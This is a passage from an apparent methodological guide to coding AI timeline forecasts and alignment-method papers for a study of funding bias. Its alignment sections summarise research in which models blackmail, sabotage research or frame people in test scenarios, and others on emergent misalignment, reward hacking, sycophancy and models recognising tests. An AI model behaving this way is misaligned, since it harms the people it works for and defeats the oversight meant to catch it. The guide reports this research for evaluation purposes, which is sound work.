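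A forecast can be made long before it is published. In September 2026, AI Impacts published the survey that gave the 2042 and 2098 dates, but it had collected the answers in December 2024. Comparing those answers with forecasts made in September 2026 would mix differences of opinion with the effects of nearly two years of news.

#### Forecasts, scenarios and extrapolations

A forecast is what the author expects. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, and a trend extrapolation shows where a line leads if it continues. All three can produce a date, and they can appear in a single document. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published a forecast for the AI Futures Project after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Their post includes these statements about the Superhuman AI Researcher:

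| Statement | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All the forecasters think it will likely arrive, if nobody deliberately slows development much | Forecast | 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much AI staff say AI speeds up their work | Trend extrapolation | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Trend extrapolation | Late 2027 |

Coders should enter the forecast as the authors' conclusion and the extrapolations separately. Lifland and colleagues have doubts about the mid-2028 figure, saying that an exponential trend may be too conservative and staff reports too bullish.

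The same group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, but the year in the title is not necessarily their median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the team says it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year." Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was around 2030 until the November 2026 update.

The condition that development doesn't slow down also needs its own entry. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development, so if readers take their advice, the condition will fail and the date will no longer apply. A coder comparing this forecast with one that allows for a slowdown should mark the difference, because allowing for a slowdown makes the predicted date later.

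### How earlier researchers turned statements into dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to reduce decades of loose predictions to comparable numbers. Using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, they separated predictions of dates from scenarios, plans and general claims about the field, and found 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI.

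Armstrong read these and gave each one a single "median" date. His rules were:

- For a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the author gives a year with a 50% chance, take that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, take the median expert's date.
- If the author predicts only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, take that date without adjusting it.

Some phrases still required judgment. "Within thirty years" could be a range, which would put the median 15 years away, or an end date, which would put it 30 years away.

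According to the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later edited the collection. The group removed duplicates, predictions that weren't about general AI, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and the results of large surveys, each of which had counted as one prediction. After the group added some missing predictions, the collection contained 65.

AI Impacts also replaced the single date with two. The first is the earliest year when the author's statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year when it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, 2080, because it doesn't say when AI will arrive.

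| Coding rule | Median prediction | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single date, original 95 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's single date, edited collection | 2030 | 2046 |
| Less likely than not until, edited collection | 2033 | 2067 |
| More likely than not from, edited collection | 2037 | 2067 |

Removing and adding predictions did not change the median, but changing the coding rule moved it by three to seven years. If coders applied different rules to two funders' studies, that alone could therefore produce a five-year difference between them. The means are much less useful because a few very distant dates dominate them.

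Neither rule is clearly better. AI Impacts notes that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates 50 years apart, but Armstrong's midpoint rule can assign them dates that far apart. The newer rule assigns a date of 3000 to a person who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, even if they expect it in 2050. A codebook should keep the original wording next to the date so that others can apply both rules.

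Neither Armstrong and Sotala nor AI Impacts reports a figure for interrater agreement, but Armstrong made it possible to check. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he linked to a copy of the data without his dates and encouraged readers to choose their criteria in advance and make their own estimates. AI Impacts' recoding used a different rule, so it shows the effect of changing the rule but not how consistently people apply the same one.

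#### The column that didn't mean "expert"

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. In their comparison, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how the person reached the prediction, and 62 predictions, the same number as in the expert group, were marked "expert authority" there.

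An expert who gave a reason could therefore count as a non-expert, while a non-expert who relied on expert opinion counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the person's field, he found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside these fields and futurism. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but the original "no difference" finding no longer holds. A funding study could make the same mistake if its spreadsheet had a column called "industry" and nobody remembered whether it meant the author's employer or the source of the grant. Each column needs a written definition in the file itself.

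### A reference point that moves

Suppose someone predicts that the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive on December 1, 2027. A coder can compare this date with the median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. On August 31, 2025, the median was April 19, 2027. By June 20, 2026, it had moved to June 23, 2028, and by that October it had moved back to September 3, 2027.

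| Prediction made on | Metaculus median that day | December 1, 2027 is |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 0.6 years later |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 0.6 years earlier |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 0.2 years later |

The direction changes twice even though the prediction stays the same. If a coder judged all three against the October median, someone whose forecast was unusually early in June would look late. The solution is to use the median from when the author made the forecast and record the gap in years. Subtracting the predicted date from the median date makes earlier predictions positive, so the gaps here are −0.6, +0.6 and −0.2.

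The codebook also needs a threshold for "about the same." A share of the remaining time works better than a fixed number of years, because six months is a big difference if the event is a year away and almost nothing if it is 30 years away. A predicted wait within 10% of the reference wait could count as the same. In June 2026 the prediction was 1.45 years away and the Metaculus median was 2.01 years away, so the prediction was 28% sooner and would count as earlier. If coders want the five-point scale used for risk claims, a 2 could mean that one wait is at least twice as long as the other.

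#### Choosing the reference forecast

The reference forecast has to be about the same event as the paper's forecast. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "general" AI system was November 2030, more than three years after the median for a weakly general system. A coder who used the wrong question would code many late forecasts as early. For a Superhuman AI Researcher, there may be no suitable outside forecast. The coder can then record how far the authors have moved from their previous date, but in a separate column, because this measures a change of mind.

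Forecasts should be compared with others from a similar kind of source. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference. People who volunteer a prediction may be more likely to have something exciting to say. A researcher who compared a company's press statements with a survey might mistake this difference for an effect of funding.

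Metaculus has its own selection problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that its forecasters seem to be people who are unusually interested in AI. Suppose this makes the Metaculus median two years too early, and that developers' forecasts average one year later than that median and philanthropies' one year earlier. Compared with a more typical crowd, developers would then be one year earlier and philanthropies three years earlier. The developers' sign changes, but the two-year difference between the funders doesn't, so analysts should report that difference as well as the signs.

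Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had mostly underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his account, a developer's forecast could be much earlier than the reference and still be closer to what happened.

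### When the date depends on AGI arriving at all

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AGI is before 2100, and when it will arrive if it does arrive by then. The median answers were 80% and 2050. So 2050 isn't the year by which the experts think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

Consider one forecaster who gives both of those answers. Let P be the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and let F(y) be the chance that it arrives by year y, given that it arrives before 2100. Then

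chance of AGI by year y = P × F(y).

For 2050, this is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To find the unconditional median, set the left side to 50% and solve:

F(y) = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625.

The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the forecaster's conditional dates. If this forecaster also shares the panel's 75% date of 2065, that percentile is between 2050 and 2065. Since 62.5 is halfway between 50 and 75, linear interpolation puts it in 2057 or 2058.

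A coder who skipped this step could get the direction wrong. For example, if another paper gives an unconditional median of 2054, that is about three years earlier than the matching date, but a coder who compared it with 2050 would record it as four years later. The correction grows as P falls. At P = 60%, the unconditional median is the 83rd percentile of the conditional dates, and if P is below 50%, there is no unconditional median before 2100.

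#### Why this only approximates a panel

The calculation is exact for one person, but the 80% and the 2050 are medians across a panel, and no single member has to hold both. Suppose a panel has three forecasters, each of whom spreads the conditional chance evenly over the 40 years centered on their conditional median:

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional median | Unconditional median |
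|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 2050 | 2051 |
| Y | 80% | 2035 | 2040 |
| Z | 60% | 2070 | 2083 |

The panel medians are again 80% and 2050. Treating the panel as one person with the same 40-year spread would give an unconditional median of 2055, but the median of the three actual answers is 2051. The panel's unconditional median is still later than 2050, because each person's unconditional date is later than their conditional one. How much later depends on the individual answers, so coders should use those if they are public and otherwise mark the date as approximate.

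How a survey team combines answers can also matter. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of combining by medians as high and confidence that this is an improvement as very low.

The coder should also carefully record the event this panel was asked about. The institute asked when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after AGI is built. It had to revise an earlier report because of an error with this type of question, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. But a footnote to the June summary describes AGI as beating "top human performance",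 which is a higher bar. The coder should copy both definitions and check the survey question itself.

### "Soon" is not the same as "alarming"

An early date can suit both investors and people worried about catastrophe, and the wording in the literature reflects this. AI Impacts calls AGI researchers "more optimistic" than other AI researchers because they predicted earlier dates. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues treat an early date as a reason to pause development urgently. A coder who read "optimistic" as "reassuring" would give opposite codes to the AGI researchers and to Lifland and colleagues, even though they made the same kind of claim.

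The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows that people who expect faster progress aren't necessarily more worried. Respondents estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters were also the most likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (69.8%), followed by experts (57.5%) and the public (42.0%). A coder who treated short timelines as a sign of alarm would expect the reverse, though these are only three groups and the pattern may not hold for individuals.

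Coders should therefore record whether the date is earlier or later than the reference before they consider whether the author likes it. These invented statements show why both entries are needed:

| | Presented as good news | Presented as bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than the reference | "New medicines could arrive years sooner." | "Governments won't be ready in time." |
| Later than the reference | "We have longer to make AI safe." | "Patients will have to wait for new medicines." |

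The funding analysis replaces d with the timing code, which is +1 for earlier, 0 for about the same and −1 for later. This matches the starting table of funder preferences, where "alarming" under timelines means an early date.

Suppose a developer and a philanthropy each pay for 100 timeline papers, and 60 in each set give early dates. Of the developer's 60, 45 present the date as good news and 15 as bad. Of the philanthropy's 60, 10 present it as good news and 50 as bad. If coders used a single "alarming" code based on tone, they would count 15 papers for the developer and 50 for the philanthropy, and readers might conclude that the philanthropy's researchers expect AI sooner, even though both sets give early dates equally often.

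Coders should base the presentation code on what the author writes about this date. If a paper gives only a date and a method, the code is "neither", even if the coder knows that the author has signed open letters about the dangers of AI.

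## Coding claims that an alignment method works

A paper can report that an alignment method removed most of a model's bad behavior and still warn developers not to rely on it. If the coding form has only one field for whether the method works, the coder has to ignore one of those conclusions.

Most alignment methods are kinds of training, but editing a model's internal workings or changing its standing instructions also counts. A test that only measures behavior is not an alignment method, so coders should treat its findings as claims about risk.

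### Four codes in place of "it works"

Each claim about a method gets four direction codes. As with risk claims, minus means reassuring and plus means alarming.

- **Improvement:** Does the model misbehave less with the method than without it? The code is −2 if the method at least halves the failure rate and −1 for a smaller drop.
- **Remaining failures:** Is the failure rate that's left below (−1) or above (+1) a limit set in the codebook?
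- **Unfamiliar conditions:** In situations the authors didn't tune the method for, does the improvement hold up (−1) or mostly disappear (+1)?
- **Sufficiency:** Do the authors call the method good enough for a stated use (−1), or say that it isn't (+1)?

A 0 means that the authors looked and couldn't tell. If they didn't address the question, the coder leaves the entry blank.

The acceptable failure rate should depend on the harm. A 1% failure rate means about 100 failures in 10,000 risky situations, which may be tolerable for flattery but not for sabotage. Even if a model passes all 300 of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate on tests of that kind could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

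### One post with four different answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Three tests give a model acting on its own a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so an average of 22% of the time.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the tests. The failure rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. The team then tried conversations less like the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much training text.

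With a limit of 5% for remaining failures, the codes are:

| Training examples | Failure rate | Improvement | Remaining failures | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the tests | 15% | −1 | +1 | Not given separately |
| Like the tests, with reasoning (larger set) | About 1% | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Advice to users | About 1% | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The second and third rows differ only in the last column. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit that they had not trained for. Training on the advice conversations reduced misbehavior in that audit, but training on scenarios like the tests did not. They call the latter risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

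The sufficiency code is +1 for all three, because Kutasov and colleagues write that their techniques are "not on their own sufficient" to ensure alignment. So the post is reassuring about improvement but alarming about sufficiency. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but this doesn't contradict their statement because Anthropic used other measures too.

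The introduction gives a failure rate of zero after training on advice conversations, but the detailed results imply about 1%. The difference may be due to rounding. With a limit of 0.5%, though, it would change the code for remaining failures, so the coder should record both figures.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the method helped. The improvement code requires a comparison of the same model with and without the method.

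At least one of the perfect scores, Haiku 4.5's, is also weak evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

### Clean scores on the usual tests

The third code matters most when a method appears to have solved the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice.

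One remedy is to mix the bad training examples with harmless ones. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Models trained with the other two remedies also misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training material. All three remedies therefore get a reassuring code for improvement and a +1 for unfamiliar conditions. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using if developers know about this weakness.

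A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for misbehavior by models acting as agents in simulations. Its main examples were chosen from cases in which the model didn't say it was being tested, though the paper acknowledges that this can't rule out subtler forms of recognition. As a different precaution, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenarios. Coders should note how a study handled test recognition next to the third code, because a new scenario is not an unfamiliar condition in the relevant sense if the model can tell that it is a test.

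Coders also need a separate set of codes for each type of failure. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when a question is reworded or when the model answers it several times. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven versions of it on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. It generally reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, but it tended to worsen sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. Depending on the version, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Averaging the results for the two failures would produce a code near zero for a method with large effects on both.

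### Ten failures, mostly in other developers' models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent the alignment methods. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on whatever scored best. They measured success by the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

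share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On a single test, closing half the gap halves the failures, so the improvement code would be −2 at 50% or more and −1 below that. The cutoff is approximate here because each figure is a geometric mean across three to five tests. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another, the combined figure is 60%.

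Two methods can close the same share of the gap but leave different failure rates. Raising a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap, and so does raising it from 96% to 99%. The first method leaves 10% of answers dishonest and the second leaves 1%. Coders therefore need the raw scores to assign the second code.

The evidence that the methods work in unfamiliar conditions is good. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the agents' own tests also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team picked for further checks kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and did better than no training in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. The code is −1.

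The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Chen and colleagues point out that each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. For example, if random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will score about 8 points too high on average. The coder should use scores from tests that were not used to choose the winner.

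Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 human safety researchers. The best automated method did better than the humans' ideas on all seven failures for which they proposed any. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The result is mainly evidence about how good Claude is at research. Coders should use the untrained model as the baseline for the improvement code and record comparisons between rival methods in another column.

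Sufficiency stays blank because Chen and colleagues don't say whether the trained models are safe enough to release. They say their tests are only proxies for behavior in real use, and the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about automated alignment research in general. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that its output could look compelling but contain critical errors that nobody notices, leaving developers wrongly confident. A coder may find that argument persuasive, but it belongs in the codes for Bowkis and Buhl's paper.

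#### Whose models, and whose methods?

All three authors list an affiliation with Anthropic, its fellowship program or the University of California, Berkeley. The ten main experiments used models from other developers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. These models had between about two and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Claude devised the methods. A coder who recorded only "Anthropic paper, method works" might assume that Anthropic had shown its own models to be safe.

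One early experiment involved an Anthropic model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The improvement code is −2 measured against the unfinished version, but would be +1 measured against the released version, because 35% of the gap remained rather than 28%. The third code is blank because the agent had been trying to improve the score on the same audit.

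For each experiment, then, coders should record who made the model, who devised the method and who ran the tests.

### Why "achieved its aim" is the wrong test

Thomson, Hartling and colleagues (2010) used a simpler rule in *Controlled Trials in Children* to code a random sample of 578 medical trials. They called a conclusion positive if the trial's authors said they had achieved their aim, negative if they said they hadn't, and unclear otherwise. Conclusions were positive in 86.0% of trials with declared industry funding and 69.1% of those without it (P = 0.028).

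This rule is reasonable for a sample that includes drugs, infant formula and incubators. It works for all of them because people who test a treatment usually hope to show that it helps.

AI safety researchers often hope to show that something fails. Lynch and colleagues looked for misbehavior in leading models and found several kinds, so their report is positive under the aim rule, which codes a result as positive if the researchers achieved their aim, even though the findings are alarming. The rule also works poorly for papers that ask an open question. Africa and Mani asked whether consistency training could make misbehavior worse, and either answer would have achieved their aim.

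The rule can hide a large difference between funders. Suppose a developer funds 90 papers that try to make a method work and 10 that try to break one, while a philanthropy funds 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second. Suppose also that four out of five papers of each kind succeed.

| | Achieved its aim | Reassuring about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's 100 papers | 80 | 74 |
| Philanthropy's 100 papers | 80 | 26 |

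The developer's 74 consist of 72 successful attempts to make a method work and 2 failed attempts to break one. The philanthropy's 26 consist of 8 successful attempts to make a method work and 18 failed attempts to break one. An analyst using the aim rule would find no difference between the two funders.

It's still worth recording in a separate column whether each paper achieved its aim. If nearly all of them did, whatever the aim, unsuccessful projects may be going unpublished.

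### The gap between results and conclusions

Coders who record the result and the conclusion separately can measure how far authors go beyond their data. *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) did this for 124 meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs. It coded a result as favorable if it statistically favored the study drug, and a conclusion as favorable if the authors favored that drug.

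Of the 49 meta-analyses with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 (55%) had favorable results but 45 (92%) had favorable conclusions. Ties to one company were associated with favorable conclusions but not with favorable results. The odds ratio for favorable conclusions was 4.09 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 12.83), or 5.11 (1.54 to 16.92) after adjusting for the quality of the meta-analysis. The unadjusted ratio implies that 55 of the other 75 meta-analyses (73%) had favorable conclusions. Results and conclusions matched very well in the meta-analyses with only non-profit ties and in those with both non-profit and drug company ties.

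The 37-point gap between 55% and 92% is more informative than the 92% alone. If companies simply chose to support meta-analyses of better drugs, we would expect the results of those meta-analyses to look better too.

The codes are open to question. In a reply to the study, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), a critic whose company writes manuscripts for drug firms checked a few of the papers with favorable conclusions but not favorable results. The second, coded as favoring the study drug, described four drugs as having comparable efficacy, which does look like a coding mistake. But nine of the 45 favorable codes would have to be wrong, with no similar errors in the other group, to bring 92% down to 73%. A *BMJ* editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, also concluded that the main findings were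 probably robust.

#### Gaps that the codebook creates

The result and the conclusion need the same rule for unclear cases. Mandrioli and colleagues used different rules in their study of sweetened drinks. They coded mixed results as unfavorable because harm to one group of people matters for public health even if other groups are unaffected. They coded inconclusive conclusions as favorable because "the evidence is inconclusive" suits a company accused of causing harm.

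But together, the two rules make the reviews without industry funding appear to stray further from their results than the industry-funded reviews. Among the 23 reviews with no known industry funding, one had favorable results (4%) and 15 had favorable conclusions (65%), a gap of 61 points. Among the four reviews that the sweetener industry funded, three had favorable results and all four had favorable conclusions, a gap of 25 points. The larger gap probably arose because reviews with mixed results and cautious conclusions were coded "unfavorable" for results and "favorable" for conclusions. Those reviews would have had no gap if both their results and conclusions had been coded "neutral".

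#### Measuring the gap for alignment methods

For alignment methods, coders can code the main result from the numbers alone, then code what the authors conclude from it. The gap is the conclusion code minus the result code, so a negative gap means the conclusion is more reassuring than the result. The main result should be the one the authors named in advance. If they named several, coders can use the middle code.

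Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt has a positive gap because a drop from 22% to 15% is a −1, but they describe it as having "only a minor impact," which is closer to 0. A weak first attempt makes the later methods look better, so this gap should not be read as spin against their own company. Coders should record whether a method is the one the authors recommend or one they use for contrast.

The gap between the scores for results and conclusions means little until the analyst compares it with the gap in other studies. Suppose a developer's papers average −0.8 for results and −1.2 for conclusions, while the comparison group averages −0.8 and −0.9. The developer's conclusions go 0.4 points beyond the results, and the comparison group's go 0.1 points beyond. Only the difference of 0.3 points might be related to funding.

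### When authors are testing their own method

Researchers usually want their own method to succeed, whoever pays them. This can conflict with a funder's preference about danger. For example, a philanthropy that expects current safeguards to fail may give a grant to a team that has spent three years building one.

The authors' stake therefore needs its own column, on the same scale as the funder preference. It is −1 if the authors devised the method or sell it, since they would presumably like a reassuring answer. It is +1 if they have a reason to want the method to fail, such as a rival method of their own, and 0 if the coder finds no stake. As with funders, the evidence should predate the paper and should not come from its conclusions. Multiplying this code by the conclusion's direction shows whether the answer suits the authors.

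Leaving out the column that records whether authors tested their own method can make funders appear to influence conclusions when they don't. Suppose 75% of papers are reassuring when the authors test their own method and 45% are when they test someone else's, regardless of the funder. A developer funds 80 papers of the first kind and 20 of the second, while a philanthropy funds 20 of the first and 80 of the second. Then 69 of the developer's papers are reassuring (60 + 9), compared with 51 of the philanthropy's (15 + 36). The 18-point difference disappears when the analyst compares the two funders separately for each kind of paper.

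Sometimes an analyst can't separate the influence of the funder's preference from that of the authors' own. Kutasov and colleagues tested Anthropic's methods on Anthropic's models, so the company and the authors probably both wanted the methods to work. Only papers in which the two preferences differ can help show which one matters.

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested seven methods that other people had proposed. One came from a 2025 paper by Irpan and colleagues called *Consistency training helps stop sycophancy and jailbreaks*, but Africa and Mani found that all seven made sycophancy worse more often than better. The two teams' experiments may have measured different things, because Africa and Mani used models deliberately trained to misbehave and tested sycophancy with arithmetic problems. The disagreement therefore isn't necessarily due to the first team's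 stake in its method.

A researcher's stake in showing that a method fails is harder to spot. Betley, who co-wrote *Conditional misalignment*, was also the lead author of the paper that first reported emergent misalignment. Researchers who discover a problem may gain when other people's remedies turn out to be incomplete, so a coder could reasonably enter +1. But *Conditional misalignment* also reports misbehavior that the earlier team missed in one of its own experiments, which is unflattering to that team.

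The authors' stake may differ across the four codes. The inventors of a method surely want to report an improvement, but they may not want to call the method sufficient, because a promising method that needs more work helps justify another grant. Unless there is evidence either way, coders should enter the authors' stake for improvement and mark their stake "unclear" for sufficiency.

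## Keeping funders' names and coders' own views out of the codes

A coder who knows who paid for a paper can create a funding effect where none exists. Suppose funders A and B each pay for 100 papers, and half of each set is alarming. The coder thinks of A as a worried foundation and B as a company with something to sell, and relies on that impression when a paper is hard to interpret. As a result, the coder marks five of A's 50 non-alarming papers as alarming and five of B's 50 alarming papers as reassuring.

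| | Actually alarming | Coded alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Funder A's 100 papers | 50 | 55 |
| Funder B's 100 papers | 50 | 45 |

The odds ratio is (55/45) ÷ (45/55), or about 1.5, though the two sets of papers don't differ. The coder got 190 of the 200 papers right.

Collecting more papers makes the false effect more convincing. With 100 papers per funder, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.61, and a careful analyst would call the result inconclusive. With 1,000 per funder and the same coding habits, it runs from 1.25 to 1.78, and the effect looks established. A second coder with the same impression of the funders would make many of the same mistakes, so good agreement between the two coders wouldn't reveal the problem.

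### What party names did to coders of manifestos

Political scientists have tested whether names affect coding, using parties instead of funders. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the real party names, then randomly added a party's name or left the statement without one. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence from the radical-right Freedom Party. Each coder marked every statement as positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

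The names of the two center parties made no difference, but the other two did. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, reprint the estimates. Converted to odds, the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more positive code by about 2.6, and the Freedom Party's name cut them roughly in half. So a statement with an even chance of a positive code when it had no name attached would have about a 72% chance as a Green statement and a 32% chance as a Freedom Party one. (The original abstract seems to describe the Freedom Party effect backwards, but the estimates clearly show a shift toward "negative".)

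Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results suggest that coders relied on the party name when a statement was ambiguous. This is a problem for AI safety, where a sentence like "the safeguards stopped most attacks" could be coded in either direction. The null result for center parties is more encouraging, since it suggests that a science agency's name may have little effect on coders. The main concern is the names of funders with a strong reputation on the question, which are the funders this study covers.

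In a funding study, if the funder's name helps decide the code, the analyst can't use the code to find out whether funders influence conclusions. This is true even though the name can help a coder interpret vague text. As Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out, a sentence about "the situation with the immigrants" probably means different things when different parties say it.

### How to mask an AI paper

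Heres and colleagues could mask a drug trial by replacing the drug names and doses. An AI paper gives its funder away in more places, so the job needs a person who won't code anything and a written routine:

1. Copy out the marked claims with enough surrounding text to make sense of them.
2. Delete authors, affiliations, acknowledgments, funding statements, links and phrases such as "in our earlier work".
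3. Replace the names of models and companies with letters, and reshuffle the letters for each paper so that MODEL A isn't always the same one. Keep relationships the coder needs, such as "an earlier version of MODEL A".
4. Replace house vocabulary with plain descriptions. "Constitution" and "Model Spec" both become "the developer's written rules for its models", because the first term points to Anthropic and the second to OpenAI.
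5. Leave every number, hedge and evaluative word alone.
6. Have a second person compare the masked text with the original, looking only for changes that could alter the direction.

For example, the invented sentence "Claude remains well below CB-2" would become "MODEL A remains well below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons." The fourth step is the risky one, because a masker who rendered CB-2 as "the most extreme threshold" would make the sentence sound more or less alarming, depending on the reader.

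After coding each text, the coder guesses what kind of funder paid for it, says how sure they are, and notes whether they recognized the paper. The study should report how often the guesses were right and how often they would have been right by chance.

#### Reading the guesses

Coders can guess funders better than chance even when the masking is perfect, because a paper's conclusion is itself a clue. Suppose a philanthropy and a developer each fund 100 papers, and 60 of the philanthropy's are alarming compared with 40 of the developer's. Coders who guess "philanthropy" for every alarming paper and "developer" for the rest will be right 60% of the time.

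Dropping the papers whose funders the coders guessed correctly would also be a mistake. In this example, the coders guessed wrong on the philanthropy's 40 reassuring papers and the developer's 40 alarming ones. An analyst who kept only those papers would find the reverse of the real difference.

Two checks avoid this. In the first, other people guess the funder from the masked methods section, which doesn't include the conclusion. The second repeats the party experiment on a small scale. Researchers give some extra coders masked texts randomly assigned the label "funded by an AI developer", "funded by a safety philanthropy" or no label, and tell them afterward that the labels were false. If the labels change the codes, the main coders' correct guesses about funders probably changed theirs too.

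### Where masking fails

Some documents can't be masked. Even with the names deleted, a coder can tell that a developer wrote a system card, and a coder who reads system cards regularly may well recognize the company from the layout. Famous results are also hard to mask. Anyone who follows the field will recognize the test in which a model resorts to blackmail, or the trial that put 153 novices in a laboratory, and the masker can't remove those details without removing the finding.

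Coders from outside AI safety will recognize fewer papers but may misread more. A reasonable compromise is to train outsiders with a glossary, have them mark every paper they recognize, and run the comparison with and without those papers. System cards should go in a separate analysis anyway, because philanthropies and science agencies publish nothing similar to compare them with.

How much does imperfect masking matter? That depends on the size of the effect. In *Conflict of interest in research on heated tobacco products* (2022), a review published as a conference abstract, two trained reviewers who had no information on the authors rated the conclusions of 211 study abstracts. Another part of the review recorded ties to the tobacco industry. Rearranged by tie, the counts are:

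| | Favorable to the products | Neutral | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry tie (122 studies) | 109 (89%) | 13 (11%) | 0 |
| No such tie (89 studies) | 18 (20%) | 29 (33%) | 42 (47%) |

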